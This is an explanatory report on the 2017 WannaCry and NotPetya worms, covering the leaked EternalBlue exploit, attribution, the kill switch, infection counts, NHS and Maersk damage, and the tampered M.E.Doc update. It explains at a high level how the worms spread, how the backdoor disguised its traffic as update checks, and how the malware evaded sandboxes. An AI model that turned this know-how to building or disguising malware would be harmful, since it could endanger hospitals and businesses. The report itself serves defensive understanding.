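# WannaCry and NotPetya: how self-spreading malware escaped its targets, and whether such damage can be predicted or limited

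## What were WannaCry and NotPetya?

WannaCry and NotPetya were malicious programs, or malware, that spread between Windows computers around the world in 2017, WannaCry starting on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June. Both encrypted data on the machines they infected, so the owners could not read it, and displayed a demand for payment in bitcoin. Malware that does this is called ransomware, and both attacks initially looked like crime for profit. Hospitals, ports, factories and government offices lost the use of their computers. US officials later estimated that each attack cost billions of dollars. The United States and several allies blamed North Korea for WannaCry and Russian military intelligence for NotPetya.

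### How a worm differs from a break-in

WannaCry and NotPetya were worms, malware that copies itself from machine to machine without anyone having to click on a link or approve an installation. A worm usually gets into a machine with an exploit, which is code that uses a flaw in software to make the machine do what its owner did not allow. The flaw in this case was in Windows file sharing, which lets computers on a network open one another's folders. Microsoft warned in *MS17-010* (2017), the support page for the repair, that an attacker could run code on a machine just by sending its file-sharing service specially crafted messages. Any machine that was switched on, within reach and unrepaired could be attacked this way.

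A patch is a software update that removes a flaw. It protects only the machines on which it is installed, so a flaw can remain open on a great many computers after Microsoft has released the patch.

A piece of malware's payload is the part that does the harm, such as encrypting or wiping files. It is separate from the means of getting in, so an attacker can deliver the same payload in different ways. Once inside an organisation, an attacker or a worm may move from the first machine to others on the same internal network, which is called lateral movement. This does not always require an exploit, because a stolen administrator's password will often give access to the next machine.

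Many serious attacks involve no worm, including an earlier one by the Russian unit that US prosecutors hold responsible for NotPetya. According to the US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) of six of its officers, the unit began in late spring 2015 by sending deceptive emails to technical staff at three Ukrainian electricity distributors. The officers stole passwords, used them to enter the networks that control the substations, and on 23 December remotely interfered with dozens of substations, cutting off power to more than 225,000 customers. At the end they ran KillDisk, a payload they had put on the companies' computers themselves, which deleted files and left the machines unable to start.

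That operation took more than half a year and hit three companies that the attackers had picked in advance. At each stage, the attackers could look at the network, decide what to do next, or stop. An attacker who releases a worm gives up most of that control in return for speed and reach. The attacker still chooses the code, the moment of release and the starting point, but after that the victims are whichever machines the copies can reach and infect.

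### From patch to attack

Both worms used an exploit called EternalBlue. By the usual account, the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence service, built it for its own operations. Microsoft wrote in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* (2017), published two days after WannaCry, that the attackers had drawn on exploits stolen from the NSA. The Hill reported in December 2017 that the agency had still not confirmed that the tools were its own.

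The theft became a public danger on 14 April 2017, when a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers released a large set of tools for attacking Microsoft products, according to the US government alert *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (CISA, 2017). Anyone could then download the files, study EternalBlue and build it into other software.

Microsoft had already fixed the flaw by then. Its response to the leak, *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017), listed twelve exploits by code name. Earlier updates had dealt with nine of them, and the other three did not work on any version of Windows that Microsoft still supported. One update, MS17-010, issued on 14 March, had blocked EternalBlue and three related exploits.

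| Date in 2017 | Event | Days after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| 14 March | Microsoft issues MS17-010 | 0 |
| 14 April | The Shadow Brokers release the tools | 31 |
| 12 May | WannaCry | 59 |
| 27 June | NotPetya | 105 |

Accounts of the attacks disagree on these gaps. In its post of 14 May, Microsoft wrote that the patch had come out "a month prior", which is right counting back from the leak but off by four weeks counting back from WannaCry.

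Both worms exploited known flaws. Every machine compromised through EternalBlue on 12 May either lacked an update released 59 days earlier or ran a version of Windows too old to have received it. Microsoft observed after WannaCry that many computers remained unpatched. On 27 June, 46 days after WannaCry had caused a worldwide emergency, enough were still unpatched for NotPetya to use the same exploit.

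People dispute how much blame the NSA deserves for having held such a tool. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called the attack another example of the harm caused when governments stockpile software flaws. A reporter raised his criticism with Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser, at the White House's *Press Briefing on the Attribution of the WannaCry Malware Attack* (2017). Bossert answered that the government tells companies about almost 90 percent of the flaws it finds and keeps roughly 10 percent for national security purposes. He said it was the North Koreans who had turned this one into a weapon and used it recklessly, but conceded that the government needed to protect its tools better. When another reporter asked whether this flaw had been among the 10 percent, he did not answer directly.

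The 90 percent figure is not really an answer to Smith's complaint, because one exploit that the government kept and then lost was enough to equip two worms, however many other flaws it had reported. Bossert's point about responsibility is stronger. Whoever made EternalBlue, someone else decided to attach it to a payload and release it.

### Who was responsible, and how anyone knows

Bossert made the American accusation over WannaCry on 18 December 2017, seven months after the attack. He wrote in the Wall Street Journal that the attack had "cost billions" and that North Korea was directly responsible, according to *White House Says North Korea Is ‘Directly Responsible’* (2017), a Reuters report in Fortune. At the briefing the next morning, he said that the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Japan had seen the American analysis and joined the accusation, and that Microsoft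 had separately traced the attack to people working for the North Korean government. He said the accusation rested on technical links to tools, working habits and infrastructure that investigators already associated with North Korea. Some of the evidence was classified, and he did not share it.

The US Department of Justice's *Criminal Complaint* (2018) against a programmer, Park Jin Hyok, is dated 8 June. The charges became public on 6 September, according to PBS NewsHour's *North Korean programmer charged in Sony hack, WannaCry attack* (2018). The department's accompanying announcement, *North Korean Regime-Backed Programmer Charged With Conspiracy to Conduct Multiple Cyber Attacks*, describes Park as a member of a state-sponsored team that security researchers call the Lazarus Group. It links the team to WannaCry and two earlier versions of it because the code resembled the hackers' other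 malware and because they had spread versions of it through the same infrastructure they used in other attacks. Investigators had also traced connections between email accounts, aliases and internet addresses, some of them in North Korea.

Similarity between programs is weak evidence on its own, because a competent programmer can imitate someone else's work. The American indictment of the Russian officers alleges that their unit sometimes built its malware to look like the work of other hackers, including the Lazarus Group. Shared accounts and servers are harder to fake, and the case against North Korea relies on both.

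The accusations over NotPetya came close together. On 15 February 2018 the British government blamed the Russian military, in the UK Foreign Office's *Foreign Office Minister condemns Russia for NotPetya attacks*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered the Russian military "almost certainly" responsible. It gave only brief reasons in public, citing several indicators of "a high level of planning, research and technical capability" in a statement preserved in Wired-Gov's *Russian military ‘almost certainly’ responsible for destructive 2017 cyber attack*. That description would fit any capable state, so the centre must have identified Russia from material it did not publish.

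The White House followed within hours, saying that the attack had caused billions of dollars in damage across three continents and was part of a Kremlin effort to destabilise Ukraine (Reuters, in The Japan Times' *White House joins U.K. in blaming Russia for 'reckless' NotPetya cyberattack*, 2018). The Australian Government (2018) joined on 16 February, citing advice from its own intelligence agencies and consultation with Washington and London. Canada, New Zealand and Denmark made the same accusation that week, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018). The six governments had not necessarily each investigated the attack independently, since Australia at least had relied partly on its allies. Ukraine also accused Russia. Moscow denied the accusations and pointed out that Russian businesses were among the victims.

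Penalties came slowly. Later in 2018, US officials cited NotPetya in a briefing explaining new sanctions on Russia, archived by The American Presidency Project. The European Union sanctioned the military unit in July 2020, according to CERT-EU, the computer emergency team of the EU's institutions. The fullest public accusation is the American indictment of 15 October 2020, which the Justice Department announced four days later, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL. It charges six officers of Unit 74455 of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence directorate. The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* names four of them as developers of components of NotPetya: Yuriy Andrienko, Sergey Detistov, Pavel Frolov and Petr Pliskin. The law presumes the officers and Park innocent unless a court convicts them.

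### Victims who served no purpose

If the governments are right about who created the malware, American officials still differ on what WannaCry's creators wanted. Bossert told reporters that the attackers had meant to cause havoc and that money was a side benefit. He reasoned that paying did not unlock a victim's computer, and that people stopped paying once word got out, which an extortionist would not want. The US Department of Justice's *3 North Korean Military Hackers Indicted in Wide-Ranging Scheme to Commit Cyber-attacks*, which covers charges filed in December 2020 against Park and two others, later listed WannaCry under ransomware and extortion, as part of a conspiracy that pursued revenge or financial gain.

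Bossert's inference is unreliable, because ransomware that cannot collect its ransom could equally be a disguise or a botched product. Two earlier versions suggest that somebody was trying to develop real ransomware.

On either reading, the pattern of victims is odd. Bossert said that Russia and China had suffered badly while the United States had suffered little, partly because a programmer found and triggered a kill switch, a condition that makes malware stop. A North Korean government that wanted to cause havoc is unlikely to have chosen to spare the United States, its main enemy, and hit China, its most important neighbour. Bossert said the pattern reflected "not the intent of the attacker, but the quality of the defenses". That probably explains most of it, although good defences make a difference only on machines that the worm reaches.

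NotPetya had a clearer aim. The British government judged that it was meant to disrupt, that its primary targets were Ukraine's financial, energy and government sectors, and that its "indiscriminate design" made it spread further. The ransom demand was a cover. Minárik, in *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in an online guide to international cyber law, reports that it had brought in about $10,000 by 4 July and that the encryption was irreversible. He also reports that 80 percent of the affected systems were in Ukraine, where the malware had entered through an update to accounting software. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) also gives a figure of 80 percent, from the security company ESET, but as Ukraine's share of the damage rather than of the affected systems.

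How far NotPetya missed its target depends on what the target was. If it was the Ukrainian economy as a whole, four in five infected systems were where the attackers wanted them. If it was only the three sectors that the British named, the share was lower, and nobody has published it. But the victims that made the attack famous were outside Ukraine, including the Danish shipping company Maersk, the American drug maker Merck, the French manufacturer Saint-Gobain and a hospital group in western Pennsylvania. Disabling a Pennsylvania hospital's records did nothing to destabilise Ukraine, and infecting Russian firms harmed the country that had launched the attack.

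Each attack had an author and some purpose, but hitting most of its known victims did not serve that purpose. Both groups were able to attack chosen targets. The GRU unit had shut off the power at three chosen companies, and the Lazarus Group, according to the American charges, had stolen $81 million from the central bank of Bangladesh in 2016. Officials called both worms "reckless", which could mean either that the attackers foresaw how far their malware would spread and accepted it, or that they misjudged it.

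In 2017, worms had no equivalent of a bomb's yield, the explosive energy that engineers can state before the bomb is used and without knowing its target. The same code could disable one organisation but not another that had installed its updates.

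## How did WannaCry spread, and what stopped it?

Each computer infected with WannaCry tried to connect to the others on its network and to random addresses across the internet. The code contained no list of targets. The worst was over within a day because a British researcher registered a web address he had found in the code.

### One infection, step by step

It is unclear how WannaCry infected its first machine. Microsoft (2017) found no direct evidence, but considered both a deceptive email and an attack through file sharing likely. How the worm spread from there is well understood, because every infected machine received the same program and researchers could analyze it.

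Lee, Mercer and colleagues at Talos, Cisco's security research group, described how WannaCry spreads. When the program starts on a new machine, it first requests a page at a particular web address, the check that turned out to be the kill switch. If nothing answers, it installs itself as a Windows service, which runs in the background and restarts whenever the computer does. The service then tries to connect to port 445, the numbered channel that Windows file sharing uses, at every address on the local network and, at the same time, at random addresses on the internet.

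When a vulnerable machine responds, the worm uses EternalBlue to install DoublePulsar, a backdoor from the same leak that lets an outsider run programs on the machine. It then sends a copy of itself through the backdoor and runs it, and the copy starts again from the first step. Meanwhile, another component encrypts the files on the infected machine's disks, on any removable drives and in any connected network folders. It also deletes the backup copies that Windows keeps and displays a $300 ransom demand. Because the encryption extends to network folders, a fully patched server can lose files if an unpatched desktop computer connected to it is infected.

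Microsoft found that the random search skips addresses that begin with 127, which refer to the machine itself, and those that begin with 224 or higher. It is equally likely to pick any of the remaining 3.7 billion or so addresses, and it does not select for country or industry.

Most firewalls block file sharing from outside, so an organisation could be online without being exposed. Rapid7 (2017), a security company that scans for devices offering file sharing to the whole internet, reported that researchers found only about 2 percent of these devices infected. But one exposed machine could let the worm into an entire organisation, because the worm also searched the local network, where computers normally accept file-sharing connections from one another.

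More than 97 percent of WannaCry detections at the time came from Windows 7, according to Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock*, a study for the security company Sophos. Many people had first blamed Windows XP, mostly wrongly, because it was an old system for which Microsoft had stopped issuing routine updates. *WannaCry*, an account written by the security company Kryptos Logic about two weeks after the outbreak, describes laboratory tests that help explain the difference. The worm infected a Windows 7 machine after several attempts, but Windows XP machines either stayed uninfected or crashed, so they could not spread it. Windows 10 was safe because the exploit code did not work on it. Windows 7 was therefore the only very common system on which the worm worked well.

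### The kill switch

The web address in the code was a long string of characters, mostly from the top two letter rows of a keyboard, as if somebody had typed it at random. Nobody had registered it on the morning of 12 May, so every request to it failed and every copy of WannaCry continued running. Cisco recorded the first requests at 07:24 UTC (8:24 am in Britain).

Marcus Hutchins, a researcher at Kryptos Logic who wrote under the name MalwareTech, came home from lunch at about 2:30 pm to find reports of hospital computers failing across the country. His *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) describes how he got a copy of the worm, ran it on a test machine, noticed the request and registered the address. He routinely registered addresses used by malware, several thousand in the previous year, and pointed them at a sinkhole, a server that records connections from infected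 machines.

Hutchins did not yet know that he had stopped the worm. Early that evening a colleague examined the code and told him that registering the address had caused the encryption, while Darien Huss, a researcher at Proofpoint, had posted the opposite. Hutchins ran the worm on a test machine to find out. It did nothing while the address was reachable, but when he made the address unreachable from that machine and ran the worm again, it encrypted the files.

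This delay may explain why accounts differ on when WannaCry was halted. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, put the halt seven hours after the start, which would be mid-afternoon in Britain. Britain's public spending auditor, the National Audit Office, examined how the attack affected hospitals in its *Investigation* (2017). It puts the halt in the evening, when the researchers worked out what the registration had done.

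The kill switch did not close the hole in Windows or recover any files. The worm could still break into an unpatched machine, but the new copy would now get an answer from the address and exit before it encrypted anything or searched for other machines. A copy checked the address only when it started, so machines infected that morning could keep attacking others until somebody restarted them or a built-in limit ended the search after 24 hours.

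It also protected only machines that could reach the address. Administrators normally block addresses associated with malware, and according to Kryptos Logic, some firewall operators and internet providers may have blocked this one, which would have left their users exposed again. Microsoft and the SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, advised administrators to leave it open. Many organisations sent web traffic through a proxy, an intermediary server. WannaCry had no code for using one, so its request failed and the attack continued. Microsoft suggested setting up a server inside the network to answer in place of the real one.

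The address also had to stay online. Attackers tried to overwhelm the sinkhole with junk traffic, some of it from Mirai, a network of hijacked devices that had caused large outages the year before. According to TechCrunch, French police seized two of the researchers' servers because they mistakenly believed the address was helping WannaCry spread.

Researchers disagree about why the check was in the code. One theory is that the attackers wanted a way to stop the malware if its spread got out of hand. Hutchins thought it was a clumsy attempt to avoid analysis. Researchers often run suspicious programs in a sandbox, a sealed test environment, and some sandboxes answer every web request, even for addresses that do not exist. A program that gets an answer from an address its author knows to be unregistered is therefore probably in a sandbox, and can exit before anyone sees what it does. Another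 piece of malware, Necurs, tests five random addresses for this purpose. WannaCry tested a single fixed address, so registering that address caused every copy that could reach it to exit.

Mackenzie also considers the sandbox theory more likely, and it fits the design better than a deliberate kill switch does, since anyone who read the code could trigger the switch and the attackers never did. But they may have intended a kill switch, designed it carelessly and then seen no reason to use it, and only they could confirm which explanation is right.

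Virus Bulletin's *The WannaCry kill switch wasn't inserted to make someone a hero* (2017) argues that researchers register suspicious addresses so often that somebody was bound to register this one. The popular story of an accidental hero therefore exaggerates how lucky the registration was. It was much less predictable that the worm's code would contain an address that could stop it.

### How many machines did it infect?

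Researchers could use the sinkhole to count infections, because each copy of WannaCry contacted it once when it started. They saw only connections from internet addresses, though, and estimating the number of machines from those connections requires several assumptions.

An office or a mobile network may put thousands of devices behind a few shared internet addresses, so counting addresses can miss most of them. Some internet providers keep changing a customer's address, which makes one computer look like several. Bitsight's *Infection counters & measurement techniques* describes both errors. Counting connections instead can also count one machine several times, because an infected machine makes a new connection each time it restarts. Kryptos Logic assumed one to three restarts a day. The worm could also break into the same machine repeatedly, adding a connection each time.

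News coverage also inflated the figures, because thousands of people clicked on links to the address. In MalwareTech's *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (2017), Hutchins excluded visits from web browsers and counted 416,989 connections by the morning of 19 May. The totals kept growing, and in December Kryptos Logic's retrospective, *WannaCry* (2017), reported about 900 million thwarted attempts, though the company stressed that these were not separate machines.

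| Figure | What it counts | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 200,000 | Computers affected | May 2017 outbreak | National Audit Office |
| 416,989 | Connections, excluding browsers | To 19 May 2017 | MalwareTech |
| About 727,000 | Internet addresses of likely victims | About two weeks | Kryptos Logic |
| 2 to 3 million | Machines broken into but not encrypted (estimate) | About two weeks | Kryptos Logic |
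| 14 to 16 million | Infections and reinfections averted (estimate) | About two weeks | Kryptos Logic |
| About 900 million | Thwarted attempts | To December 2017 | Kryptos Logic |

The usual figures for WannaCry, between 200,000 and 300,000 computers, measure something different from Kryptos Logic's figure of 14 to 16 million. Kryptos Logic also estimated that the worm had disrupted only a few hundred thousand machines before the kill switch took effect. The 14 to 16 million are break-ins after that point, including repeated ones on the same machine. Averaged over 727,000 addresses, that is about 20 per address in two weeks, which restarts and reinfections could produce without an enormous number of computers.

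The number of infected machines is very uncertain even for a single organisation. Kryptos Logic described one that had its first infection on 18 May and close to 150,000 connections a week later. Kryptos Logic inferred that at least 15,000 of the organisation's machines were infected, and possibly as many as 150,000.

Armis, another security company, used decoy computers instead. If an infected machine tries *k* random addresses in an hour out of *A* on the internet, its chance of hitting a particular decoy is 1 − ((*A* − 1)/*A*)^*k*. Dividing the number of infected machines that hit the decoy in an hour by this chance gives an estimate of how many are searching the internet for targets. The method does not depend on machines contacting the kill switch, but it misses those whose firewalls let them attack only machines on their own network.

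These counts don't show how many computers WannaCry would have encrypted without the kill switch. Kryptos Logic thought tens of millions of infections were plausible, but owners notice when a computer is encrypted, and many would have disconnected or patched their other machines. When the kill switch made the worm exit immediately, owners had no warning, so the worm could break into the same computers again for months. The kill switch prevented a great deal of damage, but it probably also inflated the later count of infections.

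### The English health service

The National Health Service (NHS) in England was among the best-known victims, although the National Audit Office said it was not the specific target. WannaCry locked staff out of devices at 34 of the 236 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals, ambulance services and mental health services. Of those 34 trusts, 25 ran acute hospitals. The malware also infected 595 general practices.

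Another 46 trusts reported disruption but no infection, although a few of their devices turned out to have the worm. Some had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, having received no timely central instructions. Others could not access records or test results because they shared systems with an infected trust. More trusts were therefore disrupted by precautions and shared systems than by encrypted computers.

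Staff went back to pen and paper. The worm infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 percent of the total. Hospitals disconnected more equipment to protect it, so some hospitals could not send scans to the doctors treating the patients. Five trusts had to divert emergency patients to other hospitals. NHS England, which ran the response, counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated a total of 19,494 by assuming the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments. At least 139 patients with possible cancer had an urgent referral cancelled. Nobody recorded how many general practice appointments were lost or how many emergency patients had to travel further.

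Hospital records allow a check on these numbers. Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019), in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*, compared infected with uninfected trusts and attributed about 13,500 cancelled outpatient appointments to infection. Total admissions at infected hospitals fell by about 6 percent that week. The lost admissions, emergency visits and outpatient appointments were together worth £5.9 million. These figures cover only infected trusts, so they do not refute NHS England's higher estimate. The researchers found no rise in deaths in emergency departments, but warned that deaths are a crude measure of harm. The harm from a delayed cancer diagnosis, for example, would not show up within a week.

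Most of the infected NHS devices ran Windows 7 and lacked the update. NHS Digital, the service's technology body, had sent out alerts on 17 March and 28 April asking trusts to install it. It could not force them to, and no formal system existed for checking whether they had. It had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Only the manufacturers could update some equipment, such as scanners with Windows XP built in. But trusts could have isolated those machines, and properly managed firewalls would have kept the worm out even at trusts that had not installed the update.

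The National Audit Office found no clear relationship between infection and inspectors' ratings of a trust's leadership. Size made more difference. Of the 34 infected trusts, 23 employed more than the median number of staff, perhaps because larger trusts had bigger Windows networks and more systems inherited from mergers. Timing probably mattered too, as 29 of the infected trusts were in the north, the Midlands or the east of England, which NHS England believed the worm had reached early, before the kill switch took effect. A further 21 trusts later turned out to have machines that had contacted the kill-switch address but locked no one out. The worm may have reached some of them too late to do harm, although security staff testing the address would have left the same trace. If NHS England was right about the timing, a trust elsewhere with equally poor defences could have escaped because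 the worm's random search reached it a few hours later.

### Altered versions

Hutchins warned the day after the outbreak that anybody could remove the check and release the worm again. People began altering the worm almost immediately. On 15 May, Check Point Research's *WannaCry* (2017) reported a version with a different kill-switch address. The company had registered the address, which was receiving about one connection a second. Kryptos Logic saw little spread from such versions and thought somebody with basic skills had edited the original file.

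A version with no kill switch appeared on 14 May. It could spread freely, but the archive containing its encryption program was corrupt, so it encrypted nothing. Mackenzie found that this file was still the most common version more than a year later. In the last three months of 2018, Sophos blocked about 5.1 million attempts to install WannaCry on its customers' machines. The attempts involved 12,481 different files, and the original WannaCry file accounted for only 40 detections. Mackenzie obtained 2,725 of the files, which accounted for nearly 98 percent of the detections. All of them bypassed the kill switch and had a corrupt archive.

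These versions lasted partly because they had no kill switch to stop them from spreading to other unpatched machines, and partly because they did not encrypt files, so owners had no obvious reason to look for them. The original had not disappeared either. Jamie Hankins, who ran the sinkhole with Hutchins, said the kill switch had prevented about 60 million "detonations" in June 2019 alone, a figure that presumably counts connections, not machines.

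Even a WannaCry variant that encrypted nothing could be expensive for its victims. On 3 August 2018, staff at TSMC, a Taiwanese chipmaker that supplies Apple, installed a new piece of factory equipment that had malware on it. When they connected it to the company's network, the malware spread to other production equipment, according to TSMC (2018). The chief executive, C. C. Wei, identified it as a variant of WannaCry and blamed "purely our negligence" rather than a hacker, according to SecurityWeek's *Chip Giant TSMC Says WannaCry Behind Production Halt*. The worm spread to 10,000 machines, according to Wikipedia's *WannaCry ransomware attack*. It made systems crash and restart continually but did not encrypt their drives, according to Anderson's *Recent WannaCry Attack on Chip Manufacturer Expected to Cost $170 Million*. Production stopped for two days, and TSMC's *2018 Annual Report* gives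 the loss as $85 million.

According to SensorsTechForum, the security researcher Kevin Beaumont suggested that the factory's separation from the internet had made matters worse because the worm could not reach the kill switch. That would be true of the original WannaCry. But the absence of encryption suggests that this variant was like the ones in Mackenzie's sample. If so, it had no working kill switch, and an internet connection would have made no difference. Installing Microsoft's patch, issued nearly 17 months earlier, would have helped.

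## How did an attack on Ukraine reach companies around the world?

NotPetya entered its first victims' networks through Ukrainian tax software. From there it could spread only to machines on the same internal network because, unlike WannaCry, it did not search random internet addresses for new victims. It still disabled companies in dozens of countries because many multinationals had connected their Ukrainian offices to their worldwide networks.

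### A tampered tax program

The Ukrainian company Intellect Service makes M.E.Doc, an accounting program. According to TechCentral, it was one of two programs the country's tax service had authorised for filing returns electronically. Eighty percent of Ukrainian businesses used it, according to Cisco Talos' *The MeDoc Connection* (2017). Foreign companies with offices in Ukraine used it too. The program regularly checked its maker's server for updates, and customers had no reason to distrust them.

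The attackers broke into Intellect Service's systems and hid a backdoor in one of the program's files. The Slovak security company ESET examined all the updates released in 2017 and found the backdoor in at least three, dated 14 April, 15 May and 22 June, but not in eleven others released between those dates (*Analysis of TeleBots' cunning backdoor*, 2017).

Every two minutes, the backdoor sent M.E.Doc's server a request that looked like an ordinary check for updates. It hid information about the machine in the request's cookies, small pieces of text that programs attach to web traffic. The reply could contain any of six commands, one of which saved a file on the machine, ran it and tried to delete it. The backdoor never contacted an unfamiliar address, so a company watching for such connections would have noticed nothing.

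The backdoor also collected email and proxy passwords, along with the EDRPOU number, which officially identifies each organisation doing business in Ukraine. An accountant might use one copy of M.E.Doc for several clients, so the backdoor collected every number it found. ESET pointed out that the attackers could therefore tell exactly which organisations were using each tampered copy.

The attackers tested the method on 18 May with different ransomware, XData. *The Subversive Trilemma*, Maschmeyer's study of five cyber operations against Ukraine, reports only 134 victims. ESET suggested that the number was low because Intellect Service had released an update without the backdoor the day before, probably to the attackers' surprise, and most customers had already installed it.

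On 27 June the attackers used an administrator's stolen password to log in to the M.E.Doc update server. They reconfigured it to forward update requests to a second server, which they controlled. Cisco Talos examined the logs and found that the redirection lasted a little over three hours. It saw no new organisation infected before or after that period.

Judging by the logs, the update of 22 June installed the backdoor, and NotPetya arrived through it on 27 June. The attackers thus had five days to see whom they had reached, and could still have called off the attack. Some accounts date the release to 22 June instead. Idaho National Laboratory's *Precursor Analysis Report* (2022), a study of the attack on Maersk for the US Department of Energy, describes NotPetya as lying dormant from that date.

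| Time on 27 June (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 08:59 | An attacker gains full control of the M.E.Doc update server |
| 09:12 | The server begins passing update requests to the attackers' server |
| 10:21 | Maersk's systems are down worldwide |
| About 10:30 | Microsoft records M.E.Doc's updater launching NotPetya on a customer's machine |
| 12:31 | The last redirected request appears in the logs |
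| 12:33 | The attackers restore the original settings |
| 19:46 | Somebody wipes the attackers' server |

### From one machine to the rest of the network

Microsoft's *New ransomware, old techniques* (2017) describes how NotPetya spread through an organisation using stolen passwords and leaked exploits. On each new machine, the malware ran a tool that extracted the usernames and passwords of people who had logged in, which Windows often keeps in memory. It could also reuse connections that a user already had open to other machines.

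It then looked for targets by trying the file-sharing ports, 139 and 445, at nearby addresses. On servers, it also queried the service that assigns network addresses for a list of every subnet, or section of the network, and the machines in each one. It did this in particular on domain controllers, which check usernames and passwords for a whole Windows network. A copy that reached a central server therefore didn't have to rely on trying nearby addresses to find the company's other computers.

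NotPetya used a stolen password to copy itself to another computer, then started the copy with PsExec or WMIC, tools that administrators use to run programs remotely. It could also infect machines that lacked Microsoft's March patch by using EternalBlue and a second leaked exploit, EternalRomance.

The patch blocked both exploits but did not stop the malware from using stolen passwords. ISACA's *Petya/NotPetya* explains that PsExec works on a fully patched machine because it is an ordinary administration tool and exploits no flaw. Microsoft's *A worthy upgrade* says that the exploits failed on up-to-date Windows 7 machines, but stolen passwords still let the malware spread. The target computer cannot easily distinguish malware using a stolen password from an administrator doing routine work.

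The two methods were more dangerous together than either was alone. Security Boulevard's *Lessons from nPetya one year later* (2018) describes a hypothetical company that has patched everything except one old test machine, where an administrator is logged in. NotPetya arrives on an accountant's computer through M.E.Doc and uses EternalBlue to get into the test machine. There it finds the administrator's password, which gives it access to the domain controller and then the rest of the network. A company that had patched 99 percent of its machines could lose nearly all of them this way. More careful administrators might limit the loss to a few machines, even at a company that had patched less.

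While it was spreading, NotPetya prepared to destroy the machine it was on. It scheduled a restart for a random time between 10 and 60 minutes later and encrypted files of more than 60 types, including documents, databases and the disks of virtual machines. If it had sufficient privileges, it also overwrote the master boot record, the part of the disk that a computer reads first when it starts. After the restart, the user saw a fake message about repairing disk errors, which hid further encryption, and then a demand for $300 in bitcoin.

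Talos found no way to decrypt the data. Maschmeyer writes that no decryption key existed. He also writes that the bitcoin address in the demand did not exist, but he must be wrong about that, since some victims paid.

### Company networks as bridges

Cisco Talos noted on the day of the attack that NotPetya did not appear to have a component for scanning the internet. An infected bakery in Kharkiv with a few computers, for example, could therefore lose all of them without infecting anyone else. Minárik thinks the attackers restricted the malware to internal networks to make it more targeted.

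For a multinational, however, the internal network could extend across the world. A company can divide its network into segments and block most traffic between them, so that a computer in the Kyiv office can reach only the few central systems it needs. Many companies instead had flat networks, in which almost any machine could connect to any other, and a worm with an administrator's password could reach any machine that the administrator could. Palo Alto Networks (2017) reported that global organisations with offices in Ukraine had seen the malware cross national borders inside their networks.

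Microsoft faced the same problem. Its security chief, Bret Arsenault, said he was woken at 4:13 am by a notice that a supplier's device in Ukraine had been infected, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks*. Within seconds, his team decided to disconnect the whole country from Microsoft's network, even though the company was closing its annual accounts and any interruption was risky. If he meant the time at Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, he was woken at 11:13 UTC, two hours after the attack began and nearly an hour after Maersk had lost its systems. Microsoft could cut off one country at short notice, and the people on duty had the authority to do it. Talos later advised companies to give their Ukrainian offices a separate network permanently.

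### Maersk

Maersk is the best-documented case, because several of its executives later spoke about the attack in public. Using their accounts, Idaho National Laboratory traced the infection to one server in the company's Ukrainian office, which had downloaded the tampered M.E.Doc update on 22 June. An administrator logged in to that server on 26 June. NotPetya arrived the next day and stole the administrator's credentials, presumably because Windows still had them in memory or the session was still open. It spread through Maersk's network in seven minutes. Maersk's systems were down around the world about 70 minutes after the attackers first redirected M.E.Doc's update traffic.

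The laboratory also asked whether Maersk could have seen the attack coming. It listed 112 signs that staff might have observed, and judged 22 relatively likely to be noticeable in the five days before the malware struck. This seems optimistic, because for nearly all of that time the server held only the backdoor, whose messages looked like routine update checks. Most of the other signs would have appeared a few minutes before the damage.

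Adam Banks, then Maersk's technology chief, said the attack had destroyed 49,000 laptops and about 3,500 of 6,200 servers, according to Computer Weekly. None of the company's 1,200 applications was accessible, and about 1,000 were lost. Maersk's chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, gave different figures at the World Economic Forum in Davos, saying the company had installed 4,000 new servers, 45,000 new PCs and 2,500 applications (IT Pro's *Maersk rebuilt hefty IT infrastructure a mere 10 days after NotPetya attack*). The machine counts may differ because Banks was counting losses and Snabe installations, but that doesn't easily explain why a company with 1,200 applications reinstalled 2,500.

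Maersk's most serious loss was its domain controllers. It had about 150, each with a copy of Active Directory, the database of users, computers and access rights without which nobody can log in. Keeping many copies protects a company if one server breaks down, but not if the same malware destroys them all within minutes. Maersk had no separate backup, according to The Cipher Brief's *Ruminations on the Most Devastating Cyber Attack in History*. One domain controller survived, in an office in Ghana, because a power cut had taken it offline just before NotPetya arrived. Two former managers of Maersk's identity systems, Gavin Ashton and Bharat Halai, have described the rescue of this last copy on the podcast The Ransomware Files.

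Maersk did not know what was in its containers until the systems were back. Staff opened and checked them by hand, worrying particularly about medicines that would spoil, and coordinated through WhatsApp groups. The company quickly set up 2,000 laptops, many of them from ordinary shops, according to its security chief, Andrew Powell, in Zeus News. Snabe said the rebuild took ten days, but Idaho National Laboratory says it took 13 days to restore the global applications and several weeks to restore everything else.

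Accounts also differ on how many ports the attack disrupted. The laboratory counts 17 terminals where cranes and entry gates malfunctioned. The Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware* says the attack affected loading and unloading systems at 76 ports. The larger figure may include ports that could operate their equipment but had lost their booking and cargo data.

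The people who ran Maersk's systems mainly blamed administrator accounts. Banks had previously worked at a payments company where staff got administrator rights only on request and for a limited time. He guessed that with that system, Maersk would have had 400 to 500 affected machines instead of 55,000. Ashton, quoted by the Polish security site Sekurak, had spent two years pushing for tighter controls. He thought patching and dividing up the network would also have helped, but he considered the management of privileged accounts the fundamental failure.

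Banks's figure is a guess, and it assumes that no administrator would have been using temporary rights on an infected machine. If he is roughly right, though, changing how one company handed out passwords would have reduced its losses from the same malware by about 99 percent.

### How many machines did it infect?

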